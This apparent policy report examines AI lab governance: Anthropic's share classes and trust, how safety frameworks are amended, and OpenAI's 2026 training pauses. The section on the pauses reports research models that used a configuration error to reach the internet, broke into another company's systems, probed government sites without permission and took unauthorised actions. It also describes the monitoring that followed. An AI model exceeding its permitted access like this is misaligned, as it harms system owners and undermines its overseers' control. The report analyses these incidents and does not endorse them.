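The settlement also did little to reduce the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. Employees can still threaten to leave together. Microsoft has somewhat less influence over OpenAI because it gave up its right to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services (Fortune, 2025). If the Foundation's directors tried again to dismiss a popular chief executive, they would have clear legal authority to do so but would face many of the same practical problems.

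### A stock market listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not in itself cancel the conditions. OpenAI could probably sell ordinary shares without changing the Class N shares or the committee's contract, and it would need the Foundation's approval for most new kinds of share that carried a vote on directors.

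Pressure to reopen the settlement would come from investors who disliked its terms. They might ask for a narrower definition of safety and security, or a deadline for the committee's decisions. The Foundation's directors and the attorneys general would decide whether to agree. In 2025 the attorneys general could demand concessions because OpenAI needed them not to object. They would have the same advantage if OpenAI asked for changes, and could refuse.

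It is less certain that the attorneys general would refuse. According to California's memorandum, OpenAI accounts for thousands of jobs in the state and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and the company promised as part of the agreement to keep its headquarters there. A threat to move would put California's attorney general in a difficult position. Both states also elect their attorneys general, so a later request may go to people who had no part in the original agreement. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported soon after the agreement that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered, and that OpenAI had not responded to a request for details of how the Foundation would stay independent.

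Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for investors to remove directors. If the stake fell to 10%, removing a director against the Foundation's opposition would take the votes of about 74% of the other shares, compared with 90% at the time of the restructuring.

A listing could strengthen outside oversight in other ways. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus, which might reveal how the committee's approval right works. More shareholders could also sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. While OpenAI is private, they need a 2% stake to do so, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation, but after a listing $2 million in shares would be enough.

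## Whether commitments would survive a change of leadership

Sam Altman's successor would inherit the OpenAI Foundation, its safety committee and the agreements with two attorneys general, along with the power to rewrite much of OpenAI's safety framework. A new leader who dislikes a predecessor's commitment could change it instead of breaking it, if the rules allow. How long a commitment lasts under new leadership therefore depends partly on who has to agree to an amendment.

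### Who can rewrite a safety framework

At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designate decides whether to change the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same procedure as a model release. Neither board has to vote, though the Foundation's committee might be able to object under its unpublished contract with the company. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but not to giving notice before changing it.

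Anthropic requires more people to agree to a change in its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board decides on it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to publish any new version before it took effect. The trustees have no vote on the policy, but the four directors they elect could block a change by voting together.

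The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 do not require a vote or advance notice for amendments, so management can change the frameworks by an ordinary decision.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, along with their reasons. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice (Meta did not) must send the new text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. Neither rule gives anyone the power to block a change. California can fine a company that breaks its framework, but not one that first weakens the framework and explains why, as long as the new version still covers the subjects the law lists.

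Companies also rewrite frameworks without changing leaders. Anthropic did so in February 2026, with Dario Amodei still in charge.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure in unusual detail. In September 2026 it asked its shareholders to approve collective voting control for seven of them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shares it listed in November belong to one of five classes:

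| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
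| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

Before the listing, holders of common stock chose two of the other three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock chose Yasmin Razavi, as loops explained in October. The founder share now decides all three elections. The founders thus gained control of the investors' seat, while the trust kept its four. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but their Class N shares give them no vote in these elections.

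The members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." That may be true, but it is not a reason to trust their successors, so it matters what happens to the seven's power when they leave.

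### If the chief executive leaves

The board would choose Dario Amodei's successor. With every seat filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three on the appointment. Amodei could remain on the board, since the founders' company can elect anyone to its three seats.

A vacancy would make this much harder. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. Neither a chief executive who had just left nor an interim replacement from outside the board could break a tie. If the rule survived the listing, an evenly divided board could fail to agree on a new chief executive. Zinner notes that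 the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so whoever gives that approval could prolong a vacancy.

The new chief executive would have less power than Amodei. He or she might have no vote in the founders' company, and would have to persuade a board whose seats are all held by the trust and the founders. A reckless successor could not rewrite the safety policy alone, but could change much of what happens in testing without amending the policy.

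The founder share would survive Amodei's departure. If he also left the founders' company, its six remaining members could split evenly over the new leader's direction. When the founders are deadlocked, their share generally follows the Class A vote, so ordinary shareholders could then decide the matter.

### If five founders leave

The founder share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of those who remain directs all of its votes:

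| Founders remaining | How many must agree |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, until the share lapses after 90 days |

Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. After four departures, two of the three remaining founders could direct 50.1% of the general vote at a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion. After a fifth, the last two would have to agree, and they would lose their votes after 90 days.

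It could take a long time before fewer than three founders remain. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that this has happened is about 10% after ten years and 51% after twenty. If the annual chance is 10%, it is 54% after ten years. Real departures would probably be less independent, because founders who quarrel over the company's direction may leave together, as several of these founders did when they left OpenAI.

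Once the founder share has lapsed, the Class A shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from then on. The trust would have more power than under the founders, because no other group could assemble a majority of the general vote as easily as the founders. But the founders would no longer be able to outvote investors who wanted to weaken the trust.

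### If founders and trustees disagree

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees would have to act through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, instead describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

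The trustees would start by trying to persuade the directors they had elected. If all four voted for a delay, the founders' three directors could not outvote them. If one refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect another, but this would take time, so they would need to hear about the danger well before the release. Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but those actions did not include an ordinary product launch.

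The founders could not use their 50.1% to dismiss the trust's directors, because the founder share carries no vote on those seats. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that they would need the employees' help to overrule the trustees. The Class E shares probably give employees this role, since Popular AI describes those shares as carrying votes on specified protections.

Anthropic's employees would matter a great deal in a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Many joined because of the company's mission and might side with trustees who had good evidence of danger. But they also own stock, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive over their board in 2023. The trustees are probably safe from founders who cannot convince the staff, but much less so from a popular founder who tells them that inexperienced outsiders are about to ruin the company.

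The founders could also be the more cautious side. Four directors who thought Amodei was holding back a safe and useful model could replace him, whatever the founders' voting power. Because the arrangement can be used against careful leaders as well as reckless ones, its effect on safety depends on what the trustees want.

### If shareholders try to end the trust

Anthropic's shareholders have less power over the trust than they had under the 2023 terms, which let a large enough majority change it without the trustees' consent. The charter at that time set high thresholds for changing the trust's rights. One way to meet them was to win 85% of the general vote, excluding votes attached to the trust's own stock.

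By October 2026 the charter had no provision letting other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way to abolish the trust over the trustees' objections had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The listing gave the founders a general veto. If they opposed a proposal to end the trust, it would get at most 49.9% of the general vote, even if every other Class A shareholder supported it. Amazon and Google, among the largest outside owners, could vote only if the law gave them the right. If the 85% threshold still applied and counted the founder share, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need the other 34.9 from Class A shares. That is about 70% of those shares, including the roughly 240 million that each founder owns.

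A split among the founders could help the shareholders, because the founder share would then follow the public vote. A proposal supported by 60% of Class A votes would win 60% of the overall vote, enough to pass an ordinary resolution. That support would not meet an 85% threshold or replace the employees' consent.

Outside shareholders can no longer end or overrule the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees acting together can. This changes the case for the power that Fried and Reiter called a kill switch, because if founders and employees hold it instead of investors, it protects management from the trustees who are supposed to check management. Outside investors who think the trustees have gone too far must hope that the founders agree.

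### Criticisms of the trust

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked labs' safety practices, argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic promoted the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety before profit, but had published too little of the agreement for anyone to check. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published on the same site, examined the charter and was more favourable. It described the protections as apparently consistent with a real attempt to make the trust independent, but did not establish whether they were complete.

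Anthropic's view of the trust as an experiment is a good reason to have an override, but not to keep its terms secret.

Another complaint is that the trust was slow to use its powers. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it was due to gain the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024. Its appointees did not make up a majority until April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to a board that had grown to seven. Kreps left about five weeks later, which ended the majority. An empty seat can matter even in a quiet month, because the trust is a safeguard against emergencies that are rare but unpredictable. If it needs months to find a director and starts looking only after a crisis begins, it will be of little help.

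Critics also question how the trustees are replaced. Zinner reports that the trustees appoint new members by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and can renew their own terms without limit. Of the five original trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained by October 2026. He served with Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, while one seat was empty.

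Anthropic's trust has thus replaced most of its members in three years, while the seven founders have all stayed. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees and now a member of OpenAI's safety committee, was an expert on AI alignment. None of the four trustees serving in October had made a career in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety among other areas, but Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke a heavyweight but noted that critics still questioned the structure. Bernanke's experience of the 2008 financial crisis may help him stay calm under pressure, but it won't help him judge whether a model's test results are alarming, so he and his colleagues will need advisers whom Anthropic's managers did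 not choose.

Critics have also alleged conflicts of interest among the trustees. Anthropic says the trust's rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company, but trustees can still have reasons to stay on good terms with its founders. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, gifts that would be worth about $120 billion in total at the closing price on November 20. A trustee who runs or advises a nonprofit could reasonably hope that some of this money will go to causes they care about. There is no public evidence that this has influenced any decision, but a rule barring the founders from funding trustees' organisations would remove the doubt.

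### Labs that have lost their leaders

No leading independent lab has yet had a lasting change of chief executive. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, before it sold access to any of its models, except for a few days after his dismissal in 2023. Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021. So nobody has seen whether their successors would keep the labs' commitments.

Inflection AI, a smaller lab that made a chatbot called Pi, gives some idea of what can go wrong. It was one of the seven companies that agreed to safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and two of its three founders, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's technology. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation and appointed a new chief executive, who turned it towards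 selling software to businesses.

Inflection had no body protecting its mission with powers like those of Anthropic's trust, but even a strong one might not have helped. Trustees can refuse to sell a company and can replace its directors, but they can't make its researchers stay. If Anthropic's founders lost a fight with the trust and left for a rival with much of the staff, the trustees would still control the company but would no longer oversee the work of the people who left.

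### Twitter after the 2022 sale

The sale of Twitter gives more detailed evidence of how quickly a new leader can undo safety work, though at a social network rather than an AI lab. Elon Musk bought the company on October 27, 2022, and immediately dismissed its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and its head of legal affairs and policy, Vijaya Gadde. Eight days later he laid off about half of its 7,500 employees.

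Twitter's trust and safety department at first lost a smaller share of its staff than the rest of the company. Its head, Yoel Roth, put the cuts at about 15%. Roth resigned on November 10. That weekend Twitter dropped about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, many of them content moderators, according to the newsletter Platformer. On November 23 the company stopped enforcing its policy against false information about COVID-19. On December 12 it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of about 100 outside organisations and experts that had advised it on harmful content.

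Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later obtained staffing figures from the company. Between the sale and the end of May 2023, its trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of safety engineers fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. The loss of engineers may have mattered more than one would guess from the total, because engineers build the tools that moderators use.

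It is harder to say how much damage this did. Hickey and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech on the platform was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before. But the rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

A binding order from the US Federal Trade Commission lasted better than Twitter's own policies. Twitter had agreed to the order, which covered how it protected users' data, in May 2022. That December Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, wrote in 2024 that long-serving security employees feared this would break the order, so they intervened and gave the writers information without direct access. The order would have achieved little without employees willing to invoke it. But unlike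 moderators defending the COVID-19 policy, these employees could point to a legal duty that the new owner had no power to cancel.

The sale of Twitter changed the company's structure as well as its leader, so it is imperfect evidence that everything depends on who is in charge, though it is often cited as such. A listed company with many shareholders became a private one controlled by its new chief executive. The purchase also left it with about $13 billion of debt, and advertisers withdrew, so almost any owner would have looked for savings.

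The role of Twitter's board in the sale also supports the case for institutional structure. When Musk tried to abandon the purchase in July 2022, the board sued to make him complete it, even though he had already said he wanted much looser moderation. He had promised shareholders $54.20 a share, far more than the stock was then worth, and directors of an ordinary company could hardly release him from that deal. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer because they may weigh the public interest against the price. An outside buyer would also need the founders' support to win a general shareholder vote.

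### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known broken promise on safety involved the departure of leaders below the chief executive. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over those four years.

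According to Fortune, prominent safety researchers left in the aftermath of Altman's return in November 2023, which had led to Sutskever losing his seat on the board. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its members to other research groups. Days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it had never received anything close to 20%.

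By these accounts, OpenAI had already broken the promise when its sponsors left. Sutskever had lost most of his influence six months earlier, which fits the view that safety depends on particular people, if those people include more than the chief executive. But demand for OpenAI's products was rising fast and computing power was scarce, so managers might have refused the team's requests even if Sutskever had kept his seat. Keeping the same chief executive was not enough, since Altman ran the company both when it made the promise and when it broke it.

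The pledge was also poorly designed to last. OpenAI did not set a yearly amount, say who would measure it, or make any director or committee responsible for enforcing it. Because the pledge was based on computing power already secured, its importance would shrink as the company grew. For example, if a lab's computing power triples each year, 20% of its first-year total is only 0.7% of its fourth-year total. A successor could have kept the promise while devoting almost none of the company's computing power to the problem. A lab that wanted such a pledge to survive its sponsors could promise a share of each year's computing power, have an outside auditor publish the figure, and require the mission guardian's consent to reduce it.

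## Whether commitments survive pressure from investors and competitors

OpenAI fell short of its 20% computing pledge under the same chief executive, so a commitment can fail without a change of leadership. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now openly give competition as a reason for promising less, and each has written into its safety framework that its precautions may depend on what rivals do. But in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, although no rival had agreed to do the same.

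### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

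The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten catastrophe. The October 2024 version added a much more likely exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

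The policy has changed eight times since 2023. These revisions bear most on how firmly it binds the company:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three | The shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of testing well |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
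| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional pledge to pause | One lab's pause might make the world less safe |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 employees, instead of all those with regular clearance, must receive unredacted risk reports | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

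Each reason is plausible on its own. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard, eight days later. An outsider cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake in the standard or fitted the standard to the security it had managed to build.

Version 3.0, the most important revision, separated the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, keeps this division and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan,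 an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were blazing ahead.

Anthropic claims that waiting alone could increase the danger. This goes further than the two-lab example, in which waiting alone reduced it a little. The claim is true only if Anthropic's research and example make other labs safer, a pause would destroy much of that benefit, and the loss would outweigh the danger that Anthropic's own models add. All three may be true, but Anthropic is judging them itself, and it profits from continuing. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," and it gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to stop.

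### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for models it calls "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding test because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

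Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close rival whose safeguards are poor or unknown, which is probably the most common situation in a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

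The new policy gives the trustees a veto in the case where competitive pressure is most likely to distort managers' judgement. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether to develop or release a model, which settles, at least as company policy, a question that the prospectus left open. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The weakness is that the managers write the report, and they do not need the trustees' approval if they conclude that the model is safe in its own right.

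In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments, including the commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, did not work there when the company made those commitments. Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers public goals. His part in the rewrite fits the view that promises weaken as new people arrive, but all seven founders were still there, and Kaplan publicly defended the decision.

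Investors' role is unclear. Anthropic announced a $30 billion investment round twelve days before it published version 3.0. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change, and raising so much money left Anthropic better able to refuse them. The company's own explanation, that rivals would not stop, seems more likely.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added an equivalent clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, which is that withholding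 a dangerous capability protects few people once another company is selling it.

Critics read the clause about rivals as permission for OpenAI to lower its safeguards to match those of the least careful lab. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments in the same revision, because it had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. The clause about rivals is at least easy to police, because OpenAI must disclose any use of it.

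Google DeepMind promised less from the start in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the May 2024 version, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development or release or take other protective steps. Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic who questioned Anthropic's trust, called that version weak and unambitious. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recast the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It argued that society gains little from one lab's precautions if the others take none. A third version, in September 2025, covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people or resist human control.

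If a lab's safety promise lapses whenever any rival releases a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the promise is less likely to hold the more rivals the lab has. Suppose each rival independently has a one-in-five chance of making such a release. The promise then has an 80% chance of holding with one rival, but only a 41% chance with four.

Conditional promises can also encourage caution, as in the two-lab example with heavier losses, but only if the labs can check on one another. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its situations applies, and proposes that outside bodies judge all the leading developers' safety arguments.

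### Scoring labs against their promises

The most systematic study of whether companies keep their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025). Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company met them. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

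Like the AI Safety Index, the study relied on what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company had poor security or only that it disclosed nothing about it. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies to show how they are meeting each commitment. The scores also cover a single period, so they cannot show whether promises weakened as competition grew. Such a measure can also miss events like the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which happened before the company ranked first.

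*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the labs' safety frameworks. Common elements include conditions for halting development, rules on how often to test, and procedures for updating the policy. The comparison is useful for seeing what a lab has committed to, but it doesn't show whether the lab would halt development if those conditions were met.

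AI companies admit to few failures to keep their commitments, and those they admit are mostly small. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year (Anthropic 2026). For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these lapses had created much danger and concluded, among other things, that its rules needed to be more flexible. Anthropic now promises that an outside party will review whether it followed its procedures about once a year, but the review will not assess whether its decisions were sound.

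Google is a clearer example of haste. It made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model widely available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge on transparency. Google denied it. Safety information is most useful before the public has the model, though the delay may have done no harm.

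### OpenAI's pauses

Against this record stands what OpenAI did between August and October 2026. It called off or postponed work that its competitors were free to continue:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | "Great cost and delays" to research, in OpenAI's words |
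| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | Eleven days of training |
| September 28 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | A planned release; a successor came out in November |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these runs are risky because they combine capable models with tools and network access. The company isolated this work more strongly and widened its monitoring. Detectors now monitor the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within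 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, and this overhead will continue long after the pause.

OpenAI's decision in August to slow development of its Astra model is a good example of a lab keeping a written promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. It acted on preliminary evidence, before it had confirmed the rating. If competition overrode every promise, we would expect OpenAI to have interpreted the tests in a way that let it continue at full speed.

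The September pause followed a different kind of failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ended on October 1. The public announcement that training had resumed, now without internet access, came on October 23.

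The shelved model is the most interesting case because OpenAI gave up a product, not just research time. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers want, but the company had to weigh that against the model's tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

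OpenAI has not said who made any of these decisions, and there is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee had to insist on them. Sam Altman favoured slowing down at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September. The pauses therefore fit the view that leaders decide, but they also fit the view that staff do, since researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and some employees had resigned.

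The cost of the pauses to OpenAI is also less certain than it looks. The company gave no dollar figure, and Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that short of computing power loses less by pausing if it can use some of the idle machines to serve customers. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, which may be too short for many customers to move to a rival.

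OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and Beaumont reports that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, criminal investigations or new laws. OpenAI announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. In the two-lab example, a lab waits if it expects to suffer enough of the damage itself, and that may be what happened here. The pauses are good evidence that a lab under competitive pressure will accept a delay of some weeks to deal with a danger that has already embarrassed it, but weaker evidence that it would accept a year's delay to prevent harm that would fall mainly on strangers.

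OpenAI has since tried to turn the response into a rule. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify it.

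### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's commitments were tested when it had to describe them to potential shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It will place outside evaluators inside the company on its own initiative, but treats any slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. This position is consistent with version 3.0 of its policy, so Anthropic did not invent it for investors.

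Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business depends on "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That is in tension with its safety policy, which defines a "highly capable" model by its ability to automate AI research. On his reading, Anthropic has told investors that it must reach the point at which its policy would in some circumstances require it to delay.

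Anthropic's finances offer evidence both for and against its ability to withstand pressure from investors. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its operations were bringing in cash. A lab with that much money can survive an investor's threat to withhold funds, the weakness Weiss identified. But Anthropic had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which probably measures a narrower category. The $800 billion commitment is about six times the company's cash and twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion.

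These spending commitments make a long pause expensive even if no shareholder complains, because the company must pay much of the bill whether or not it has a new model to sell. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. If delaying a model by one month also delayed that growth by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower than planned for as long as the growth lasted. This is an upper estimate, since customers would keep using the old models, but the faster revenue is growing, the more a delay can cost.

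Playing down how much safety could reduce profits may also make it harder for a company to accept lower profits later. Shareholders would seldom win a suit over how the directors balance profit against safety, but those who relied on the prospectus when they bought shares could claim instead that the company misled them about its intentions. A franker warning in the prospectus would have protected a future board that wanted to stop development against that claim.

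### The antitrust suit

If no lab will slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together, but that raises a problem under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly responded favourably that day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

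In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have made them, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. As evidence of earlier coordination, the plaintiffs cite the July statement about pacing AI development that employees of several labs signed. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer also argues on safety grounds that the public should not have to rely on private deals between powerful companies.

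The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Executives who publicly praise a rival's proposal have done more than behave alike, but they have not necessarily promised to carry it out. OpenAI's pauses are also weak evidence of an agreement, since the company had its own reasons for pausing.

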